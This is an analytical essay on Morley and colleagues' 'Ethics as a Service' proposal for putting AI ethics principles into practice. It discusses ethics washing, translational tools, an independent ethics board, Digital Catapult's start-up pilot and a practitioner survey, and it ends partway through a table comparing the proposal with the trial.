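# "Ethics as a Service": Morley and colleagues on why AI ethics principles failed, and what became of their proposal

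## Why did the paper say AI ethics principles had failed?

*Ethics as a Service*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in June 2021, proposed a way to put ethical principles into practice inside companies that build artificial intelligence. Jessica Morley, the lead author, was a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, as were her co-authors Jakob Mökander and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The other three authors, Anat Elhalal, Francesca Garcia and Libby Kinsey, worked for Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre that supports start-ups.

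Morley and colleagues were writing after many organisations had published AI ethics principles in the late 2010s. These are short statements of value, such as fairness or transparency, that an organisation says its AI systems will respect. Google, IBM, Microsoft, Intel and the European Commission's expert group on AI all wrote some. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, announced a set that its 36 members and six other states had agreed to adopt, and three days later a Beijing academy with government backing released fifteen principles. By April 2020 Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, had collected more than 160 such documents for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, and only ten had a practical means of enforcement. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* lists 167 and stopped taking new entries in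 April 2024 for lack of resources. Corrêa (2023), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, covered 200 guidelines and recommendations.

Most of these documents want roughly the same things. A European project called AI4People, with Floridi in the chair, found 47 different principles and reduced them to five, according to a case study in REF, the periodic assessment of British university research. Morley and her co-authors use those five throughout:

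- Beneficence: the system benefits people and the environment.
- Non-maleficence: it is robust and secure, and protects privacy.
- Autonomy: people keep the power to decide, including the power to decide what to hand over to a machine.
- Justice: it is fair.
- Explicability: people can understand how it works and hold someone accountable for it.

### Five ways to misuse ethics

Agreement on values did not prevent bad faith. Ethics washing means making a show of ethical commitment instead of changing conduct, often to look responsible or delay regulation. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, called it "bluewashing", after the greenwashing of polluters, and described it alongside four related malpractices. A company might, for example, set up an advisory group with no power and publicise it widely, for much less than it would cost to fix the underlying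 problem.

Ethics shopping means choosing, from the many available codes, the principles that already fit what a company does. Two firms can then both claim that their AI is ethical, but outsiders cannot tell whether they hold themselves to the same standard. Ethics lobbying means using a voluntary code to delay, weaken or avoid legislation. For example, a firm facing a bill on face recognition might argue that its own code makes the law unnecessary.

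Ethics dumping is doing questionable work abroad and bringing the results home. In Floridi's example, a company trains a face-recognition algorithm on personal data in a country with weak data protection, then deploys it in the European Union, where the training would have been illegal. Ethics shirking is doing less and less ethical work in places where it seems to bring less return. Floridi suggests the gig economy as an example within rich countries. He blames shirking on unclear responsibility, because people do less when they think the duty belongs to someone else.

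### The search for tools

If principles are too abstract to guide a programmer, an obvious remedy is to provide something more concrete. *Ethics as a Service* uses the term "translational tools" for any method, checklist or software that helps turn a principle into a design decision. Four of its six authors had already looked for such tools. For *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) searched two academic indexes, a preprint server and Google between February and July 2019. They checked more than 1,000 results for relevance, for whether a developer could act on them, and for whether they applied across industries. They reviewed 425 sources, some of them pure theory, but gave no count of the tools.

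They sorted what they found into a grid, with the five principles as rows and seven stages of development as columns: the business case, design, gathering data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. Using the row for non-maleficence, a developer could start from a list of seven privacy principles, carry out a privacy impact assessment at the design stage, and run a program that strips out unneeded data before training. She could then train the model to resist inputs that an attacker has doctored, check during testing that an autonomous agent never deliberately picks an action it believes unsafe, and finish with a privacy audit.

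Almost all the tools for beneficence were for the planning stages of development, and the grid had almost no tools for deployment. The largest group was for explicability at the testing stage. It included statistical methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Morley and colleagues thought this group was the largest partly because explaining a model looks like a problem that mathematics can solve.

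They doubted that such explanations do much for the person who receives them, and gave the example of a lender that turns down a mortgage applicant because of her gender. A "counterfactual" explanation tells her what would have changed the decision. The lender can choose from many such explanations, for example that she needed a higher income, more collateral or a smaller loan, and these may all be true even though none mentions her gender.

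Most of the tools were also hard to use. They had little documentation and required a lot of skill, although 79% of technology workers in a survey the authors cite wanted practical help with ethical questions.

### Too flexible or too strict

"Ethics as a Service", published in 2021, argues that almost every AI ethics tool is either too flexible or too strict. These terms come from the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who also identified a third failing, unpredictability. The 2019 review kept all three, but the later paper mostly treats unpredictability as part of the problem of what systems do after launch.

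A tool is too flexible when it lets the company decide what a principle means. The company can then choose the meaning that suits it, which is ethics shopping at the level of code. Later evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) of 161 studies of people who build AI commercially. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each meant, then defended their model with the measures they had picked.

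A tool is too strict when it fixes the answer in advance. Morley and colleagues argue that applying ethics takes judgement, because the risks and competing interests in a hospital differ from those in a school, and because what a society finds acceptable varies by place and changes over time. People often disagree about how to interpret a principle, so a strict tool enforces one interpretation, which depends on whose views its makers listened to. People may also use an AI system in ways its builders never intended, but strict rules treat it as a finished product that will keep behaving as planned.

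Morley and colleagues picture a "Goldilocks" setting between flexible and strict, but flexibility and strictness may not lie on one scale. A fairness toolkit can be both too flexible and too strict, since each measure is a rigid formula and the user is free to choose among the formulas. Moving such a tool towards the middle would not help much. It matters more who chooses the formula and whether anyone else can challenge that choice.

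### Three faults

Morley and colleagues describe three faults in the tools besides being too loose or too rigid. One is that nobody tests whether the tools work, even though they set the standard for judging algorithms. The paper borrows the word "extra-empirical" for this. Practitioners can therefore choose a tool for its convenience, with no evidence to show whether it works. Some kinds of explanation can even hide a pattern of injustice that they were supposed to expose.

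Another fault is that tools can detect a problem, such as a biased dataset, but offer very little guidance on what to do next or who should do it. Some tools do propose a remedy, but it is a technical one for a harm with social causes. And when practitioners define the test themselves, it comes to reflect their own preferences more than society's.

The last reason is that companies treat an ethics tool as a one-off. Someone completes the checklist and forgets it, so ethics is considered in the business case but has dropped out of the code by the time the system launches. The authors want companies to review a system at three points at least. Validation checks whether it is the right system to build. Verification checks whether the company is building it in the right way. Evaluation checks whether it still works as it should once people are using it, or needs changing.

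For software that ranks job applicants, validation would mean asking whether the employer should rank people by software at all. Verification would mean checking whether the training data and the measure of a good candidate are sound, and evaluation would mean checking whether the rankings are still reliable a year later with different applicants. (Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" more narrowly, for checking a trained model before release.) Morley and colleagues warn that without repeated review, a tool can do harm by giving its users a false sense of security.

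The abstract of "Ethics as a Service" makes a stronger claim than the paper's evidence supports. In the body, Morley and colleagues say there is little evidence that any tool makes algorithmic systems easier to govern, and that we cannot yet know whether the tools help disadvantaged groups. In the abstract, they say that closing the gap with tools is "currently ineffective". Their literature search can show that nobody has tested a tool, but it cannot show that the tool fails.

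### Vagueness or power?

Morley and colleagues still defend principles. They reject the charge, made by critics such as the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, that principles are too vague to be of practical use. They compare principles to a country's constitution, which nobody faults for failing to regulate medical appliances, because it supplies the foundation and ordinary legislation supplies the detail.

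The comparison to a constitution works as a defence of abstract principles, but less well as a description of what companies had signed. A constitution has a legislature to fill in the details and, in many countries, courts that can strike down whatever conflicts with it, and a government cannot simply replace it with another. Morley and colleagues had pointed out in a 2019 footnote that AI principles have no legal grounding, so any country or company could switch to a different set for convenience or competitive advantage. Only ten of the more than 160 documents had practical enforcement.

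AlgorithmWatch takes a middle position. It says a public promise is "not meaningless", since employees, campaigners and academics can try to hold the company to it. But if the company sets up no governance mechanism, outsiders may fairly assume the promise is window-dressing, and it is up to the company to prove otherwise. On that view, a company would have to show that its principles deserve comparison with a constitution.

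A harsher criticism is that the vagueness is deliberate. Critics writing for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, listed complaints from 2019 that industry had dominated the Commission's expert group and crowded out civil society, and that Silicon Valley had gained undue influence over the whole debate. They still thought ethicists could usefully interpret broad norms. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called its guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague" (recounted in Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, 2026). Floridi, who sat on the same group, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He considered the guidelines a significant improvement and the closest thing the EU had to an authoritative public standard. If Metzinger is right, better ways to translate principles into practice won't solve the problem, because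 companies benefit from principles that don't bind them. The remedy would then be law or some other outside force.

Morley and colleagues concede much of this. They say the gap between principle and practice may exist partly because influential companies want to keep AI ethics self-regulated and hold off legislation. They accept that bad actors can manipulate tools, and that any process left wholly to a company's own practitioners may end up as only ethics washing. They also acknowledge that companies have limited incentive to look hard at technologies that are "both profitable and powerful". In 2019 they had also noted that a firm that moved first on ethics might put itself at a competitive disadvantage.

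Morley and colleagues do not concede that the motive they name calls for a different kind of answer. They go back to designing a better procedure, one that spreads responsibility beyond the company, and they say little about why a company with the wrong incentives would agree to it.

If translation is the obstacle, companies given a perfect tool would use it, but if power is the obstacle, they would use it when it was cheap and drop it when it delayed a launch. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed offer some support for both accounts. More than 100 of the 161 report that policies and tools are too abstract to apply to real development work, which is the translation problem. More than 120 report that companies give ethics work low priority next to other AI development. The details support the power account somewhat more. Practitioners describe pushback from leadership when the work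 would cost money or delay a release, and more support when a customer asks for it or a regulation is coming. This evidence comes mostly from interviews, and it is easier for practitioners to blame management than their own training. Still, the pattern runs from 2019 to 2025, even though the tools became more familiar over that period.

### Has anyone shown that the tools work?

Several teams have since looked into the complaint that nobody tests the tools, which makes it the easiest to check. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, started with 243 tools and chose 27 of different kinds, along with 37 publications that discuss how people evaluated them. They separate usability, or how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, or whether using it causes the intended change. For example, a form for documenting datasets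 is usable if engineers can fill it in and effective if people then misuse the data less often.

Nearly all the evaluations concerned usability. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, and two of those covered early trials of workshop guides, one of them in a classroom. Many studies gave a single participant the tool and a public dataset. In a company, the person who discovers a bias usually works in a team and may need a manager's permission to act on it, so these studies miss the stage where the tool is most likely to fail.

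Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined 226 tools and found any evidence of checks for usability or effectiveness in only 82 (36%), even though they counted hypothetical case studies as evidence. The gaps in the 2019 grid also remained. About 60% of the checked tools address statistical modelling, while 23% address deployment. Fewer than 10% are for the communities that the systems affect.

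Papademas and colleagues analysed the 938 tools that were in the OECD's public catalogue in July 2025 and found relatively few for explainability, whereas Morley's team had found many for explicability. Much of this difference probably comes from how the tools were categorised. The 2019 grid put documentation, traceability and explanation in one row, but the OECD lists transparency separately from explainability, and transparency is the most common aim in its catalogue.

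The newest review, by Deng and colleagues, shows that part of the original complaint is out of date. Before 2022, studies repeatedly found that practitioners barely knew the fairness toolkits existed. Studies since 2023 have found people using and adapting the toolkits in daily work, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. We still don't know whether the tools make systems fairer or safer. Two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, and the review covers what practitioners do and say without measuring what happens to the people their systems affect. It also left out papers that test a tool without involving practitioners, but those papers could not show what a company did differently as a result.

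On that point the 2021 complaint stands, and some evidence now supports the warning about false security too. In a 2020 experiment, data scientists trusted an interpretability tool's charts without fully understanding them, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same over-trust. Nearly all of this research concerns older systems that predict or classify. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how much of it applies to generative AI, where practitioners already struggle to define a fair output.

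## What does Ethics as a Service propose, and does the reasoning hold?

Morley and colleagues propose a procedure rather than a better tool. A company would follow the same steps for every system it builds but could reach different answers in different settings. They call this "procedural regularity and public reason", meaning that the company acts predictably and gives reasons that outsiders can examine. They expect the results to be publicly defensible, not perfect. They compare this with privacy engineering, where engineers follow a systematic method to reach an acceptable level of privacy without assuming that the same safeguards suit every product.

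A company that worked this way would commit to justifying every design decision by a common set of principles. It would agree these principles with everyone its products were likely to affect, and review them every year or so. It would also commit to following a set procedure for turning each principle into technical standards that suit the case, and to arranging oversight at the validation, verification and evaluation stages.

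The paper compromises between tools that are too flexible and tools that are too strict by fixing how a company makes decisions but not what it decides. Outsiders can then see whether a company skipped a step, even if they disagree with it about what fairness means. But a company can follow every step and still arrive at the answer that suits it, which is why Morley and her co-authors don't want practitioners to run the whole process alone.

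### Inside or outside the company?

An obvious safeguard is an ethics audit, a structured check of whether a company's conduct and systems match stated ethical principles. But outside auditors may lack the access, know-how and computing power to review a system properly. Trade secrets and concerns about consumer data can keep them from seeing the material they need, and fast-moving development teams often leave little documentation. Outside auditors also tend to examine only one part of a system, and to do so after launch, when it may already have harmed someone.

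In 2020 Deborah Raji and her co-authors suggested having a system audited by a dedicated team of employees who had not built it. The team would have full access and could look for harms in advance. Morley and colleagues see some promise in this, partly because software companies already review their own code. They also worry that if outsiders take over ethics completely, employees will become worse at spotting problems and feel less responsible for them. But employees who audit their own employer have a conflict of interest.

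The paper's other compromise is to split the work between insiders and outsiders. Morley and colleagues explain this by analogy with cloud computing, in which customers rent computing over the internet. With software as a service, such as web-based email, the provider runs everything and the customer just uses the finished program. The ethical equivalent is an outside body that writes the principles, sets the process and carries out the audit. The paper's term for this is "devolved" responsibility, because the company has handed it to a third party.

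With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents servers and storage and controls whatever runs on them. The equivalent in ethics is a company whose own staff write the principles, design the process and audit themselves. Morley and colleagues call this "centralised", meaning that all the work is done inside the company.

Platform as a service falls between infrastructure as a service and software as a service. The provider maintains the operating system and storage, and customers build their own applications on top. Ethics as a Service copies this arrangement, with an independent board as the provider and the company's staff as the customers.

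The analogy makes the split easy to remember, but it pairs outside control with strictness and inside control with flexibility, although an outsider who depends on the company's fees may be lenient and an in-house team may be strict. Cloud providers can also suspend customers who break their terms, while the board in the paper has no such power.

### Who does what

The board would draw on several disciplines. Its members could not be company employees, but they would have access to the company's documents, data and code.

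| Task | Independent ethics board | Company staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical code | Negotiates it with the people it affects | Justify their decisions by it |
| Process for the three reviews | Designs it | Follow it |
| Meaning of each principle in context | Defines it | Define it |
| Tools | Supplies a range that is "proven-effective" | Choose from the range and use them |
| Public record | No stated duty | Publish what they decided, who decided it, when and why |
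| Audit | Regularly audits the whole company's behaviour | No stated duty |

The paper gives both the board and the company's staff the job of defining principles in context. Most likely, the board sets the process for defining a principle and the staff then use it to write the definition. In that case, staff still decide what fairness means, which is the same freedom that made the tools too flexible. If the board decides instead, the company is again taking its rules from outside.

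The duty to supply proven tools is also a problem. Morley and colleagues complain in the same paper that nobody tests the tools, so a board that took this duty literally would have had almost nothing to offer in 2021.

### A worked example

Suppose a start-up is building software that screens CVs for employers. Staff test it on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and it selects 300 (30%) from group A and 180 (18%) from group B. An applicant from group B is therefore 60% as likely to be selected as one from group A (18% ÷ 30% = 0.6).

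At validation, staff follow the board's process and ask whether this is the right system to build. The code that the board has already negotiated with job-seekers and employers requires fairness, so staff now have to define fairness for this product. They could require equal selection rates for the two groups, or an equal chance of selection for qualified applicants from either group.

The chosen definition of fairness will determine whether the software passes. Suppose that 500 applicants in group A and 300 in group B are qualified, and that the software selects 300 people from group A and 180 from group B, all of them qualified. It has selected 60% of the qualified applicants in each group, so it is perfectly fair if fairness means an equal chance for the qualified, but it falls well short if fairness means equal selection rates. And if the start-up learned who counts as qualified from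 an employer's past hiring, that measure may itself be biased.

Suppose staff define fairness as equal selection rates and set 0.8 as the lowest acceptable ratio of group B's rate to group A's. At verification, they pick a fairness toolkit from the board's range and use it to measure the ratio, which is 0.6. To reach 0.8 with group A's rate unchanged, the software would have to select 24% of group B, or 60 more people than it does now. The engineers find that the software marks applicants down for gaps in employment, so they remove that feature and test again. Staff then publish a record of the definition, who chose it and when, and why they rejected the alternative.

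At evaluation, some months after launch, staff measure the ratio again on real applicants, who may differ from those in the test. The board audits the company, checking whether staff followed the process, whether the results are justifiable under the definition they chose, and whether the company is genuinely committed to ethical conduct. It might conclude that staff picked 0.8 because they knew they could reach it.

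Morley and colleagues add that an algorithm can be fairer than another one, or than its own earlier version, but never fair or unfair in absolute terms. They compare fairness to speed. They also want a way to close down systems that breach the principles. This is compatible with fairness being relative, just as roads can have speed limits although speed is relative, but someone has to decide what counts as a breach, and in this example the company's own staff decide.

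### The two theories underneath

Morley and colleagues base the proposal on two philosophical theories, which they use to distinguish it from the more technocratic ethics service that Google was planning. One is Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is justified by open discussion among everyone it affects. The board's code is supposed to get its authority from this kind of discussion. The people affected must therefore take part in the negotiation and be able to change how the company designs the system.

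Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that people who all endorse "fairness" may reasonably want incompatible things. Agreement on a code's principles therefore doesn't extend to the technical requirements derived from them, and each step of the translation needs its own justification. In the CV example, job-seekers helped agree that the software should be fair, but staff chose between the two definitions of fairness without them. Job-seekers could read the published reasons and object afterwards, but Habermas's theory seems to require more.

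The other theory is distributed responsibility, which concerns outcomes that many people's small actions produce together, even though none of the actions is wrong alone. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argued that everyone who helped cause such an outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. People can escape responsibility by showing that they were not involved. The main purpose is to prevent harm, because people who know they will all be held responsible for a harm have a reason to restrain one another.

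Floridi illustrates this with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules allow at most two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined a pair, the court held in 1948 that all three were responsible, because any of them could easily have fixed the problem. In a 1931 case, four boats were moored in a row where the limit was three. The court blamed only the last to arrive, because the others could not easily have fixed the problem.

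This theory explains why Morley and her co-authors want several parties involved, but it fits their division of duties awkwardly. Once the tasks are split, engineers can say that the board designed the process, and the board can say that the engineers chose the definition. Everyone can still be held answerable for the result when the work is divided, but the paper does not say that its scheme would ensure this. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* makes a similar objection to the theory in general, that recognising that responsibility is distributed doesn't settle how to distribute it, since some parties may be more responsible than others and nobody may know what each contributed.

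The Dutch cases suggest a further difficulty. If responsibility depends on who could have fixed the problem, a board that cannot stop a launch is in much the same position as the three boats already moored.

Ethics as a Service also takes a mechanism from Floridi's earlier work. The system should combine good actions until they make a difference, and isolate bad ones, such as attempts at ethics washing, before they do damage. In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012), Floridi said such policies work through incentives and disincentives, which he called the political and legislative side of ethics, and through technology that makes good conduct easier. The 2021 paper adopts the goal but provides no incentives.

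### Can the board stop anything?

Near the end of their paper, Morley and colleagues list questions for future trials, several of which concern weaknesses in the proposal. Their scheme has the board audit a process that it designed itself, and they ask whether this would tempt members to make their work look more successful than it is. They also ask how to select board members, whether paying them would create a conflict of interest, and how the scheme should vary with a company's size and sector.

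They also don't say who decides to stop a project. The board has to set out "mechanisms for closing down" a system that breaches the principles, but nobody in the scheme has the authority to use them. If the CV software still scored 0.6 and a large customer wanted it next week, the company could launch it even if the board objected.

Something similar happened at Axon, a maker of weapons and police technology that set up an AI ethics board in 2018. According to IMD, a business school, the board at first led Axon to rethink several ventures. Axon then announced that it was developing drones equipped with Tasers as a response to school shootings, and nine board members resigned, saying they had urged the company not to proceed.

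A contract could give a board more power. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes a board that is a separate legal entity and can bind the company through a contract. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, has a similar separate structure, with a trust and a limited liability company. Such a board could also contract with several companies, which might make it less dependent on any one of them. This would fit into Ethics as a Service with little change, but a company would still have to choose to sign.

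The paper's list of open questions omits secrecy, although a footnote suggests that board members could sign non-disclosure agreements in return for access. Staff, by contrast, must document their decisions in public. The most independent people involved might then be unable to speak, leaving the public with only the company's account. An audit can still work under confidentiality, since financial auditors see private records and then publish an opinion. But the paper does not require the board to publish anything.

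The list also omits companies that don't want to take part, and nothing in the scheme requires them to. Morley and colleagues suggest matching the amount of oversight to the risk, partly because audits are expensive and could overburden some sectors, but they don't say who would impose this oversight. A company interested mainly in its image could adopt the cheaper parts, such as a code and a board, and put off the audits.

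### Criticism of boards and audits

Some later writers have adopted the proposal. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) endorses it but warns that outside audits assess a system only once it is on the market. Others have criticised ethics boards in general, and their objections are relevant to the proposal even though they don't discuss it.

*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that ethicists contribute little of independent value if they may correct an algorithm but not question its use. If a policing tool is biased, for instance, they need to be free to ask whether the police should use such a tool at all. Ethics as a Service answers this well on paper, since validation means checking whether the company is building the right system. The answer is weaker in practice, because the company could go ahead even if the board said no.

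In *What is AI Ethics?*, Alpsancar (2023) treats boards and audits as ways for an industry to check its compliance with its own rules. She reports critics' concerns that contracts between board members and the company create an imbalance of power. Critics also say that Meta's board has drawn attention to content moderation and away from the design of the newsfeed and advertising. Morley and her co-authors can reply that their board would audit the company's whole behaviour and that its code would come from negotiation with outsiders. They have a weaker reply to Alpsancar's broader claim that industry initiatives cannot overcome this imbalance without other regulation.

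### The comparison with medicine

Morley and colleagues say that people in medical and research ethics have successfully turned abstract principles into practical protection, which encourages them to think AI ethics could do the same. But Mittelstadt had already argued that AI development lacks four things that make principles work in medicine.

One is a common aim, since doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interests. AI companies owe their main duties to shareholders. The CV start-up's customer is the employer, and nobody involved has a duty to put a rejected applicant first. Fear of bad publicity may make the company take her seriously, but only while the public is paying attention.

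Medicine also has a long professional history, and some of its main reforms followed terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history. They may also never learn how their decisions affected people.

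The third difference is in methods. Hospitals have ethics committees, institutional policies and precedents, so clinicians rarely have to reason directly from high-level principles. AI development had no comparable methods shown to work in real companies.

The last is accountability. Patients can sue for malpractice, and a doctor can lose her licence. The IEEE and the ACM, two of the largest professional associations in computing, can expel members, but expelled members can generally keep working. In a meta-analysis Mittelstadt cites, which pooled the results of many studies, merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

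None of this refutes the proposal. Mittelstadt also regards ethics as a process and recommends independent ethical auditing and transparent review. Ethics as a Service tries to supply the methods he found missing, and years of published cases could begin to give the field a history. It does much less about aims and accountability, whereas Mittelstadt wants binding accountability structures and suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems such as face recognition for the police.

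The 2021 paper's description of medicine supports Mittelstadt's argument here. Morley and colleagues write that medical and research ethics have always combined law with policies, procedures and discussion, but the scheme they build on this model leaves out the law. Alpsancar accepts Mittelstadt's comparison but still thinks medical ethics can serve as a blueprint if AI borrows more of it, for instance by turning some high-risk software work into a formal profession.

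Research ethics is probably a closer model than clinical medicine, because a research ethics committee reviews other people's projects, as the proposed board would. But the committee can refuse approval before a study begins.

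## What did the authors' own trial and survey show?

Digital Catapult had been running parts of the scheme for almost three years when "Ethics as a Service" came out. Its accelerator, Machine Intelligence Garage, opened in 2017 and gave AI start-ups free computing power and business advice. Morley and colleagues describe its ethics support as a "partial pilot", made up of an independent board, a framework of questions and consultations with the start-ups. Because all three predate the paper, the pilot can show how some parts of the scheme worked, but it was not designed to test the whole scheme.

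Most of the authors also had a stake in the trial. Floridi chaired the board, and three of the others worked for Digital Catapult, which partly funded Morley's work. The paper discloses this in a footnote. Floridi also wrote the forewords to the two main reports on the trial, and almost all the evidence comes from the organisation that ran it.

### The committee and its questions

Digital Catapult (2018) launched the ethics committee that July. A steering group, which included a specialist in financial law and the head of the Open Data Institute, oversaw the principles and tools. A working group, later renamed the advisory group, met the start-ups.

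The committee released its framework in September 2018. It has seven headings, such as "use data responsibly" and "consider the business model", each with a list of questions. One is whether people can remove themselves from a dataset and from any model trained on it. Another is what happens to a start-up's data if someone buys the company. Jeremy Silver, Digital Catapult's chief executive, said that "enforceable rules" might put companies off at such an early stage (Digital Catapult, 2018). The committee first tried the questions on start-ups because such companies have little time for abstract discussion and would therefore be a hard test.

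The framework in the 2021 paper has four levels. The five principles are at the top, followed by the seven headings that interpret them, the questions that apply the headings to a product, and a catalogue of tools. A developer could start from non-maleficence, move down to "use data responsibly", ask whether her team has examined its data for bias, and finish with a software library for detecting it.

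From 2018, each start-up joining the accelerator had a consultation with two members of the advisory group. Some went on to a "deep dive" lasting about a year. In the first three months, workshops produced an ethics roadmap for the company. Quarterly meetings followed, and the year ended with a case study.

### What the start-ups asked for

Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020) covers the period up to April 2020. By then more than 35 companies had received a consultation, two deep dives were complete and six were under way.

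Start-ups commonly equated responsible use of data with obeying the law. Some said the questions didn't apply to them because they collected no personal data, and others said they complied with the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law. The advisers had to keep explaining that neither answer was enough. In one case, managers at a manufacturing site could add workers to an application only after the workers had received a consent request through the software, but a worker may not feel free to refuse an employer.

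Start-ups also kept asking for a checklist. Digital Catapult refused because it thought a checklist would encourage companies to do the minimum for a stamp of approval. The refusal left some start-ups unsure which problems to tackle first. They also wanted to know who should be responsible for each issue, since the person who checks the training data for bias is probably not the person who makes hiring fairer. Digital Catapult's *Challenges to Responsible AI Adoption in Industry* (2021), written with organisations that deploy or buy AI, also found that roles and responsibilities were hard to define.

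By the 2021 paper's standards, the framework is a flexible tool, because a start-up decides which questions are relevant and nobody grades its answers. The consultations made it harder to skip a question, but the committee had decided to advise companies rather than judge them. Digital Catapult defended this choice by arguing that companies are not usually simply ethical or unethical, and that they speak more openly when they won't be judged.

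That may well be right, but under Ethics as a Service the board that helps a company also audits it. If start-ups were candid because nobody was judging them, they might tell such a board less.

The 2020 report describes "universally high levels of interest" among the start-ups and says the work was already having a positive impact, but it doesn't measure that impact. The start-ups were also unusual, because Digital Catapult's *Machine Intelligence Garage Impact Report 2021* (2021) lists having "assessed the ethical impacts" of the product among the conditions for admission. In a survey for the same report, 76% of start-ups said ethics was a critical and consistent part of their decisions. There is no figure from before they joined, and companies receiving up to $100,000 in cloud credits have some reason to answer favourably.

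### The Loomi case

The most detailed evidence about a single company is Digital Catapult's *Unveiling the commercial value of the responsible use of AI* (2021), published that February. Loomi had about ten staff and was building a virtual assistant that sorts a user's email and news. Its adviser drew up a roadmap with five milestones:

- Within a month: write clear policies on user information, and explain the product's terms in plain language.
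- Within three months: explore the consequences for different groups of people, and document the datasets.
- Before a soft launch or a change of business model: hold a workshop with outsiders, plan for the failure of the business, and find evidence for marketing claims.
- Every six months: carry out an ethics review.
- Within a year: consider asking academics to study the product's benefits, risks and possible bias.

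Loomi added a "why am I seeing this?" button to its recommendations, restricted which staff could see which data, and stopped storing the raw text of emails. It also began showing users a range of opinions unless they chose otherwise.

The roadmap also led Loomi to examine its training data more closely. The prototype had learned from the emails of about 150 people at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, so it could handle corporate and financial jargon but little informal writing. Loomi realised that it needed more varied data. It also built a more detailed model of how concepts relate to one another, and the system's accuracy eventually rose from 60–70% to 98%.

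The case study's main commercial claim is that Loomi "experienced an increased 45% conversion rate" among people visiting its website. If 10% of visitors had signed up before, this could mean a new rate of 14.5% (a rise of 45%), 55% (a rise of 45 percentage points) or simply 45%. Digital Catapult gives no starting rate, number of visitors or dates, and there was no comparison group. It admits that the growth is hard to credit to clearer communication alone, though Loomi said this was its biggest change at the time and much else had stayed the same. The 45% figure would not meet the standard the adviser had set for Loomi, which was to back up its marketing claims with evidence.

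Most of these changes also suited the business, since any company selling an assistant wants it to be accurate and easy to understand. The case therefore provides little evidence of what happens when ethics and profit conflict. The one clear drawback was that Loomi delayed its launch to fit in the deep dive, which its founder, Al Ramich, called "a serious time commitment" and not right for every start-up. He still rated the benefit to the company ten out of ten. The items on the roadmap were only recommendations, and Digital Catapult acknowledged that Loomi might not have finished them all.

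Another company that did a deep dive, Alchera Technologies, tracks vehicles and pedestrians using sources such as CCTV. It concluded that its ethical obligations mattered as much as its legal ones, which affected how it approached work in countries with weaker data laws. Ethics dumping happens in this situation, so Alchera's case would be a better test than Loomi's, but the impact report doesn't describe what Alchera did differently.

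### The survey of practitioners

In *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) sought views from outside the accelerator. They shared an online survey through social media and mailing lists and received 54 responses. They also interviewed six people from start-ups, big technology companies and the public sector, finding the start-up interviewees through Machine Intelligence Garage.

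Nearly all respondents (91%) said that designing AI products ethically was very important, but many had a narrow idea of what this involved. When asked which principles their company claimed to follow, 41% named privacy and security, and only 7% named autonomy or solidarity.

Only 6% of respondents, or about three people, had used an external ethics audit. Fewer than two-thirds were confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think about ethics. Interviewees said that practitioners who take on responsibility without support from senior management risk retaliation and burnout. One said of doing the right thing that "we just don't know what that is or how to do it".

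Just 13% said that the executive team should be responsible for ethical design. Morley and colleagues treat this as a sign that practitioners lack support from senior management, but the question was about who *should* be responsible, not who was. Another 24% thought that everyone involved should be, which could include executives.

The authors conclude that practitioners are motivated mainly by the law, because it seems to be the only thing that justifies extra spending on ethics. Companies have to pay for data protection, whereas the return on other principles is unclear. This fits what the advisers heard in the consultations.

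The survey supports the conclusion only indirectly. Respondents most often named better social impact (46%) and consumer trust (43%) as benefits. And since data protection was already compulsory, a company would probably list privacy among its principles whatever its motives.

The authors call the work a pilot study. The sample is too small for statistical significance, all the interviewees were in Britain, and some participants may have misunderstood the questions and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The paper also gives employers for only 40 of the 54 respondents. It reports that 36% came from start-ups, but it counts 15 such respondents, which is 28% of the full sample.

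If law is the main motive, a voluntary scheme has a problem. Morley and colleagues reply that legislation is slow and sets out what companies could do, not what they should do. They want some mechanism besides the law to give ethics "teeth". But they also suggest requiring AI companies to have a whistleblowing policy that outsiders can audit, and probably only a government could require that. Several interviewees also said they would prefer enforceable standards, and some suggested compulsory insurance against ethical harms.

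### How much of the proposal did the trial cover?

The trial covered much less than the full division of duties between the board and a company's staff.

| Part of the proposal | What happened at Digital Catapult |
|---|---|
| Independent board | In place, with members from several disciplines; no reported inspections of start-ups' code |
| Code negotiated with the people it affects | One framework for every start-up, written with the committee |
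| Fixed process for three reviews | A consultation on joining, and encouragement to return to the questions at each stage |
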